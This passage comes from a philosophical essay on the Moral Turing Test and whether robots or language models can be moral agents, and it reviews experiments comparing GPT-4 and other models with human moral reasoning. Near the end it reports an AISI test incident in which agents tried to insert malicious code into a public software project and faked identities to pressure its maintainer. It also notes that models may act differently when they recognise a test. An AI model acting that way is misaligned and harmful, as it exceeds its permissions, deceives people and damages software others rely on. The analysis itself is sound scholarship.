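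Parthemore and Whitby base their alternative on the work of Peter Gärdenfors, who describes concepts as regions in a space with several dimensions. A colour, for example, has a position defined by its hue, saturation and brightness. Parthemore and Whitby locate moral concepts along three axes of their own, and use lying as an example. On the axis of generality, lying falls under moral action and includes cheating on your taxes, which includes cheating on your 2012 income taxes. On the axis of abstraction, a lie told to cover another lie is more abstract than an ordinary lie, and a mask that presents a false face is more concrete. The axis of alternatives separates lies of omission from lies of commission.

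Mapping the hospital robot in this way might show that it understood queue-jumping in great detail but did not know that keeping quiet about a diagnosis could be a form of lying. Anyone deciding which jobs to give the robot would find this more useful than a pass or a fail. But the examiner would still learn all of it from the robot's words and actions. If Searle's man in the Chinese room could fool a judge, he could presumably fool this examiner too, though it would take him longer.

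The more serious disagreement is about what the outward signs indicate. Parthemore and Whitby hold that a moral agent must act for the right reasons, be aware of itself as the one responsible, and be alive. By "alive" they mean roughly that it continually produces and maintains itself, so a living thing need not be biological in the usual sense or have evolved. They present these conditions as placing the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a lifeless machine is a moral agent. That person has to explain why we should hold the machine responsible and not take the claim as a metaphor.

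Parthemore and Whitby do think we should sometimes treat a machine that isn't a moral agent as if it were one. Their example is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony made until 2006. They think kicking an AIBO is wrong in a way that abusing a laptop isn't, mainly because the AIBO behaves like a dog and has a dog's place in its owner's life. This is an odd example, because it concerns whether we can wrong the machine rather than whether the machine can do wrong. But they contrast it with military robots, where the question is plainly about responsibility. A newspaper that reports that people were "killed by a drone", rather than by a soldier using one, encourages readers to blame something that can't be responsible. Parthemore and Whitby want armies to set out in advance how responsibility is divided among operators, manufacturers and commanders.

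If they are right, we have to decide how to treat a machine by considering the consequences of the treatment as well as how convincingly the machine behaves. Those consequences may be good in a home but bad on a battlefield. Johansson could reply that the drones of 2012 gave no reasons for what they did, so they would have failed her test. That reply works for those drones, but an army could one day field a drone that explained itself well, and its commanders would then have an even better excuse.

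Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who don't cite Johansson either, consider whether a test that ignores inner life can test morality at all. Aristotle distinguished being good from acting well, and Kant thought that a moral action had to come from a good will. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm accept that inner states may matter, but they set the question aside for practical reasons. They worry more about the limits of formal systems. Prior had suggested that we could infer our obligations automatically if we knew everything about the situation and the relevant moral rules. Nobody has that knowledge, so Gerdes and Øhrstrøm expect every formal system of ethics to give an unacceptable answer in some case.

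Gerdes and Øhrstrøm illustrate this with the film *I, Robot* (2004). After a car accident, the detective Spooner and a twelve-year-old girl are drowning in a river. A robot works out that Spooner is more likely to survive, saves him and lets the girl die. Spooner believes a human would have tried to save her, and he never forgives robots for it. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm connect his reaction to the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup, who thought ethics begins with the fact that other people's lives are in our hands. On this view, the robot's calculation left out what it owed to the particular child in front of it.

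But Spooner's complaint is about what the robot did. A judge could have described a similar accident in a Moral Turing Test and noticed that the robot's answer was cold. So the story is a reason to put harder cases in the test, but gives little support to the idea that inner life matters apart from behaviour. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also concede that humans have to revise their moral views when real life confounds them, and that this limitation may not disqualify a machine from passing. Johansson doesn't require the robot to be good, so on her account a bad decision doesn't rule out moral agency.

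An engineer who has to approve the hospital robot might object to using imitation as a test. A machine can pass by deceiving the judge or by reaching acceptable answers through bad reasoning, and it may have to perform worse than it could in order to seem human. It would be safer to design the robot so that people can inspect each step of its reasoning and verify beforehand that the steps lead to acceptable decisions. This is a strong case for using verification to decide whether to let the robot near patients.

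Verification doesn't show whether the robot is to blame when something goes wrong. If anything, it makes blaming the robot harder, because the more exactly the designers can predict what the robot will do, the more natural it is to hold them responsible. Johansson could welcome the extra evidence about how the robot reasons, but she would then face Johnson's independence argument.

### What a robot's history might rule out

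Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), two philosophers at the University of Helsinki, make the strongest version of the independence argument. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, they argue that a robot's history would deprive it of autonomy even if it had all the capacities that moral agency requires. They cite Sullins as someone who would attribute responsibility to machines, but their claim applies to any theory based on what a machine can do. On their view, even if only robots with real understanding passed Johansson's test, those robots wouldn't be responsible, because they would be "products of engineering".

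They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, whose account of autonomy considers how an agent came to have its values. Two nurses with exactly the same character, both callous towards old people, illustrate the idea. One became callous over twenty years of making excuses for herself and ignoring colleagues who objected. The other was kind until last night, when surgeons secretly altered her brain to make her just like the first. In the morning each leaves an old man to die. The nurses would give the same answers in any test, yet most people would blame only the first.

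A robot seems to resemble the second nurse, since people put its values into it. Some philosophers think that a team of humans and machines could be a moral agent and that a robot in it would carry part of the team's responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partially responsible either.

The usual answer, which Behdadi and Munthe credit to Johansson among others, is that nobody chooses their own starting point. They quote a version by Thomas Powers, who compares a child's DNA to software and hardware and her upbringing to instructions from outside. If being shaped by others rules out independence, then humans aren't independent either, and it is hard to exclude every possible machine with a condition loose enough to include humans.

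This works well against the bare claim that designed things can't be responsible, but less well against Hakli and Mäkelä, who can say they object to a particular kind of history. Parents influence a child who gradually becomes able to argue with them, whereas the surgeons bypassed the nurse's judgement. Johansson's side needs a reason to think that programming a robot is more like bringing up a child than like operating on the nurse.

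Matheson (2012), in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Machines*, starts from an example by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, in which neuroscientists program a man named Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. As an adult, Plum deliberates and decides to murder someone called White. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible, and that Plum doesn't differ in any relevant way from a man whose harsh upbringing made him selfish, or from anyone in a world where earlier events determine everything.

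Matheson replies that "programming" can mean two things. Strong programming overrides an agent by stopping him whenever he is about to think unselfishly. Weak programming only gives him an initial character, which later experience can change. A strongly programmed man isn't responsible for his selfishness, for roughly the same reason that a man isn't responsible for emptying a till with a gun at his head. But weak programming gives Plum his first character, so it had nothing to override. Matheson suspects that people who still excuse Plum are imagining a soul that the neuroscientists pushed aside. He concludes that sufficiently complex machines can be morally responsible.

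The same distinction explains why the second nurse seems innocent. The surgeons replaced the character she already had, but a new robot has no earlier character for its first programming to replace. Hakli and Mäkelä could still insist that an agent has to assess values by her own judgement before they are truly hers. But a small child has no judgement with which to assess her first values, so the dilemma about upbringing returns.

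Matheson's reply does not cover everything engineers do to robots. If the hospital robot had spent two years learning to be patient with frightened relatives, and the company then installed an overnight update that made it brusque, the robot would be in much the same position as the second nurse. Most manufacturers would want to keep the power to make such changes. The independence argument may therefore hold for most robots that a company would be willing to sell, even if it does not hold for every possible robot.

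Behdadi and Munthe also ask whether Johansson's approach could apply to independence, so that we would attribute independence to anything that showed the usual signs of it. The case of the two nurses makes this difficult, because they behave identically on the morning of the death and a judge could tell them apart only by finding out about the operation. A test of independence would therefore have to include an investigation of the past, which courts often carry out but the Moral Turing Test omits.

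### Behdadi and Munthe's reading of Johansson

Most of these critics write about behavioural tests or machine responsibility in general, but Behdadi and Munthe discuss Johansson by name. They present her as the representative of what they call the epistemic argument, which is that we know other minds only by their outward signs, so we should treat anything that shows the signs of a mental state as having it. They compare this argument to Dennett's intentional stance.

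They see an important difference between Johansson's position and that of Floridi and Sanders. As they interpret it, Floridi and Sanders' "mind-less morality" appeals to intellectual economy, the idea that we should do without a concept that requires consciousness if we can. Johansson's argument removes the need to do so. She can say that a moral agent must have beliefs and desires, and perhaps consciousness, while we go on attributing all of these by the signs we already use, so we don't have to revise the concept of a moral agent to apply it to a robot.

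This leaves open what Johansson thinks consciousness is, and Behdadi and Munthe describe three possibilities in a note. She might think that consciousness is distinct from its outward signs, but that in practice we need only attend to the signs. She might identify consciousness with the signs, so that a robot that showed them would lack nothing further. Or she might suspend judgement about the nature of consciousness and make only the practical point. They consider the last interpretation the most charitable because it commits her to the least controversial philosophy.

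The choice of interpretation would matter if better evidence turned up. Neuroscientists might discover a reliable physical mark of consciousness that is missing from a robot that has passed the Moral Turing Test. Floridi and Sanders could ignore the discovery, since their criteria don't mention consciousness. If Johansson identifies consciousness with its outward signs, she would have to deny that the scientists had found such a mark. On the other two interpretations, she should take the discovery seriously and might have to withdraw the robot's status as a moral agent, at least if she thinks agency requires consciousness.

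Johansson calls her approach "functionalistic", which fits this interpretation badly. Behdadi and Munthe distinguish the epistemic argument from the functionalist view, and they list Johansson among those who have defended the claim that consciousness is essential. But they rely on her 2010 paper, and the label comes from the 2013 summary of her thesis. She may have moved closer to functionalism by then, or she may have used the word only for her way of attributing agency. The wording of the thesis slightly favours the second explanation, because she writes that robots should be "considered" agents if they behave as if they are, rather than that they are agents.

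Behdadi and Munthe think little depends on the answer. They think the debate is too confused about its key concepts to help people decide what to do with actual machines, so they propose replacing the question of what makes something a moral agent. Their new question is how far machines should take part in human practices that normally assume moral agency, and on what ethical grounds. Behdadi pursued this in a doctoral thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency* (2023), which also covers animals.

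In the hospital, this would divide one large question into several smaller ones. An inquiry into the old man's death might ask the robot for its reasons and give them weight. The staff might correct it and expect it to take the correction into account the next night. Neither practice would imply that the robot should apologise to the family, or that its apology could replace the company's. Behdadi and Munthe suggest that we might extend responsibility to very advanced machines gradually, as we do to children as they grow up.

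They acknowledge that this creates its own problem. A rule that excludes all machines from a practice may also exclude some humans who belong in it, and a rule broad enough to include all those humans may admit machines that don't belong. Blame is especially difficult. If we blame whoever it is socially useful to blame, we may have to explain why we exempt infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities. If we blame only those who deserve it, we need to know what makes someone deserving, which returns us to the old dispute about understanding, freedom and consciousness.

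Behdadi and Munthe accept that arguments from that dispute can still serve as reasons for or against including a machine in a particular practice. Johansson's test would then have a narrower use than she gave it. Passing it might be a good reason to let a robot explain itself to the inquiry, where a mistaken judgement about its mind would do little harm, but a much weaker reason to end the inquiry at that point.

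## Language models and the Moral Turing Test, 2021 to 2026

When Johansson published her argument, no machine could have made a serious attempt at the Moral Turing Test. Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it, changed that. In 2021 Jiang and colleagues introduced an early one, Delphi, which gave verdicts on short descriptions of conduct that often matched what people would say. But Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that predicting people's judgements differs from reasoning well. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers in arithmetic would also reproduce their mistakes. Johansson also asks for reasons, and within two years of Delphi's introduction, some models could give them in fluent prose.

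### Better answers that may have given the machine away

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic version of the test. They analysed responses from 286 American adults, sampled to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity.

Each participant read ten pairs of short passages, with both passages in a pair explaining why the same act was or wasn't wrong. Half the acts were moral offences, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and half only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. One passage in each pair was by a student on an introductory philosophy course, and the other was by GPT-4, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The researchers picked the best passages from 68 students but kept GPT-4's first answer to each question. They limited GPT-4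 to 600 characters, but its passages were about a quarter longer on average than the students'.

At first the participants didn't know that a machine had written anything. For each pair, they chose the author who seemed more virtuous, trustworthy, intelligent and so on, or stated no preference. Scores for each quality ran from −10, for preferring GPT-4 in all ten pairs, to +10, for always preferring the student. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality, and −1 for virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. There was no difference for compassion. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, which requires that the machine not be judged less moral than the human. But its lead was small on the qualities that mattered most. A score of −1 for virtue means that a participant favoured GPT-4 in only one more pair than the student.

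The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. The typical participant was right about seven times in ten. Participants did best on the case of a man who tried on a shirt in a shop (82% correct) and worst on a case of arson (58%). GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, which requires that judges can't reliably tell machine from human.

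Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of GPT-4's passages may have given it away, just as a teacher can tell that a parent wrote a child's homework because it is too good. This problem led Allen, Varner and Zinser to propose the comparative test. The evidence that quality gave GPT-4 away is thin, though. When participants said how the passages differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length, while fewer than half mentioned how rational the explanation was. They also gave these answers after learning about the chatbot, so they may not have known what had helped them identify it.

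Before they were told, only seven people had guessed that any of the passages came from a machine. People who aren't looking for a machine may well not notice one, and they are more like a grieving daughter reading a hospital's letter than a judge in a Turing Test.

Participants also answered general questions on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever become conscious (2.28), but leaned towards holding AI systems responsible for the information they share (3.52). Taken literally, these answers mean many people don't share Himma's view that only a conscious being can be responsible. But some participants may have been thinking of the companies that make the systems.

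### Repeating and extending the experiment

GPT-4's advantage over the students may have come from its prose. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared a later model, GPT-4o, with a more skilled writer, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. The difference in nuance was not significant. Clumsy prose can't explain this result, because Appiah writes well, although raters might still prefer a chatbot's manner to a columnist's.

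Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, studied how judges' suspicions affect their opinion of an answer. They used old models from the GPT-3.5 family, so their figures are little guide to what current models can do, but the judges' behaviour is still interesting. Thirty people and two models answered 60 questions, some trivial and some about dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Another 153 people then tried to tell the human answers from the machine ones, and received a small payment each time they were right. They were right 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one.

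In the hardest dilemmas, where the person deciding would have to do the harm directly, these judges agreed more with the machines' answers than with the humans'. But overall they agreed less with any answer they believed a machine had written, whoever had actually written it. Garcia and colleagues describe people as preferring the machine's justifications but not crediting the machine with writing them.

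This gives Johansson some support. She wants robots and humans to face the same criteria, and these judges seem to have applied different ones as soon as they suspected a machine. Hiding the source prevents that prejudice. A second result is less favorable to her. Garcia and colleagues had a model rewrite one set of machine answers to make them shorter and add typing errors, and in the hardest dilemmas detection fell below 60%. Adding typing errors can bring a robot closer to passing the test, but it doesn't make the robot a better candidate for blame.

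Aharoni and colleagues hadn't asked GPT-4 to sound human, so its failure in the original test shows only that people could recognise it without such instructions. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that three AI systems could pass the ordinary test when given suitable instructions, as people picked out the human no more often than chance. The conversations were short and not specifically about morality, but it would be surprising if moral questions alone were enough to expose such a system.

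A machine might also pass because the test is easy. Experimenters usually include only relevant facts in a dilemma, and words such as "steal" point to the moral issue. To test how much this helps, Kilov and colleagues asked people to compare answers from six language models with answers from members of the public, first on published dilemmas and then on twelve new ones without morally loaded language, in which the important facts were mixed with irrelevant ones.

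They analysed the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each respondent a score *β*. The probability that judges prefer respondent *i* to respondent *j* is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*βᵢ* − *βⱼ*)).

Judges were asked who best identified the morally important features, and the responses were scored against a baseline of 0 for members of the public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 on the published dilemmas, meaning that judges preferred its responses to the public's about 53% of the time. It scored −0.35 on the new dilemmas, where judges preferred its responses about 41% of the time. Two other models also did significantly worse than the public on the new dilemmas, while GPT-4o and two more did about as well as the public.

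The hospital robot would need this skill. If asked, it would say that a child's breathing matters in triage, but on the ward it has to notice the girl's breathing during a handover about missing forms and a broken lift.

In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than the public on any of the questions. Perhaps ordinary people are good at answering them. Or perhaps the judges, who were also ordinary people, couldn't recognise better reasoning, in which case a Moral Turing Test with such judges would be a poor measure of moral reasoning.

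Seth Lazar, one of Kilov's co-authors, has since taken a more optimistic view. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. In their sample, free-form answers from three leading models covered about 68% to 72% of the points. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write the lists themselves, as the philosophers had, coverage rose to between 84% and 89%. The philosophers also missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of the philosophers'. The models seem to have left points out of their free-form answers that they could produce when asked for a list.

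But a far smaller model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81% with its list and only 54% in its free-form answers. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that small models have plenty of moral knowledge too. Alternatively, list coverage may be too easy a measure to separate good moral reasoners from weak ones. Either way, being able to list a consideration when asked is different from using it unprompted, and Johansson's test should measure unprompted use.

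### What a model says and what it does

None of these experiments is quite the test that Johansson needs, which would examine a robot's behaviour and the reasons it gives for its own judgements. Aharoni's participants read isolated passages about what strangers had done. They couldn't ask follow-up questions, and GPT-4 had made no decision that it could be asked to justify. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object more generally, as Arnold and Scheutz had before them, that the test examines conversation when morality is mainly about action.

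In 2023 chatbots mostly produced text, so there wasn't much conduct to examine. By 2026 people were using models as agents to carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, which made it possible to compare the models' statements with their actions.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a routine cybersecurity evaluation in which it had deliberately given AI agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unsanctioned action by some of the agents against real people and organisations. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a publicly developed software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's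 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the test.

A typed conversation might not have revealed any of this beforehand. A judge could have asked an agent whether it is wrong to trick a stranger into accepting harmful code, but a sensible answer wouldn't have shown whether the agent would do it.

We most readily blame people who steal knowing that it is wrong, so the incident doesn't by itself show that Mythos 5 couldn't be responsible. If the model would have condemned such an act in conversation, the mismatch between what it says and what it did might show only hypocrisy.

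But we call people hypocrites because their principles still have some influence on them, and this usually shows when they hesitate, make excuses, or stop because the victim turns out to be a friend. A conversation about ethics doesn't show whether a model's principles influence it in this way. A judge would have to watch the model work, ideally over many tasks and with no sign in them that anyone was checking.

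That last condition is hard to meet, and if a model recognises a test, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act outside one. The same difficulty arises with a nurse who is careful only when the ward sister is watching, though the sister can more easily check unannounced.

### Bohn, Gudmunsen and Semler

Just as experimenters were starting to run the test, the philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn argued in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) that passing it is enough to establish that an artificial intelligence acts morally. Diane Proudfoot criticised the paper the same year, and Bohn replied in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

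Bohn supports the fifth step of Johansson's argument as reconstructed earlier, which says that a robot that passes the Moral Turing Test has shown what we accept as sufficient from humans. Whether this also supports her conclusion depends on what "acting morally" means. If it means acting for moral reasons, a robot that can do it is at least a plausible candidate for praise and blame. If it only means doing what is right, Floridi and Sanders could accept Bohn's thesis and still refuse to blame the robot.

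The AISI incident casts doubt on any such claim about sufficiency when the test consists of conversation. A defender of the test could reply that passing shows an ability to act morally, which a machine might have and not use. But conversation would then be the only evidence of that ability, and it is easier to imitate than months of decent conduct. The defender would have a stronger case if the test also assessed conduct.

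Gudmunsen rejects functionalism in machine ethics and argues that a moral agent must have internal intentional states, such as beliefs and intentions of its own. Performing correctly does not make something a moral agent. This view directly contradicts Floridi and Sanders, but it conflicts less with Johansson. If she is making the epistemic argument, which treats outward signs as evidence of mental states, she can agree that the states are necessary and say that the test provides evidence of them. Gudmunsen and Johansson would then disagree about the inference from a convincing performance (the fifth step) to responsibility (the sixth). A language model trained on millions of human explanations is a hard case for that inference, for the same reason as a robot that a company has trained to apologise.

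*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) gives Johansson more support, though with conditions. Semler defines a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. This requires four capacities: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that none of them requires phenomenal consciousness.

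Intentional action requires beliefs and desires. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can want a marker pen in the same way. Moral concepts seem harder to have without feeling, because a being that has never been in pain appears to lack something important about pain. Semler replies that such a being could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do, and that this would be enough for it to work out its obligations.

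Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities involved in moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and reach the right conclusion in a similar but new case, none of which obviously requires feelings.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must have some sense of what pain and pleasure are, even if it hasn't felt every kind of pain. Semler answers that moral understanding depends less on our own experience than we suppose. We can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine its suffering, and someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters. But everyone in these examples has felt something, as Semler concedes, so the examples don't settle whether a being that had never felt anything could understand these things.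 Semler falls back on putting the burden of proof on those who think some feeling is indispensable.

Himma would add that blaming something that can't feel shame is pointless. Semler accepts that some practices, such as praise meant to make the agent happy, would be out of place, but thinks an unfeeling agent could still deserve praise for helping a stranger because it was the right thing to do. By the same reasoning, the dead man's family could be correct to blame a sufficiently capable hospital robot even if shouting at it was useless.

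Semler's account removes one of the main objections to Johansson's conclusion, but it fits badly with the third step of her argument, that nobody can decide who has semantic understanding. If moral understanding consists of abilities like those on Hills's list, an examiner can check for them. Johansson might welcome this, since it would replace that premise with a description of what her test should look for.

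Her fifth step is weaker, at least if the test is only a conversation. Semler says the argument doesn't support looser accounts of machine agency, including those of Floridi and Sanders and of Sullins, because they leave out capacities that moral agency requires. One of these capacities, responsiveness to reasons, has three parts. An agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as reasons, and have what Semler calls regulative control, meaning it would decide differently if the moral reasons were different. Kilov's cluttered dilemmas test the first part, and several models of early 2025 did badly on them. Regulative control is harder to test in conversation, where a judge hears only what the agent says it would do. The AISI incident doesn't show whether Mythos 5 has regulative control either, because an agent that acts wrongly in one case might still have held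 back if the harm had been greater. To find out, researchers would have to change the moral facts of a task and see whether the agent's decisions changed.
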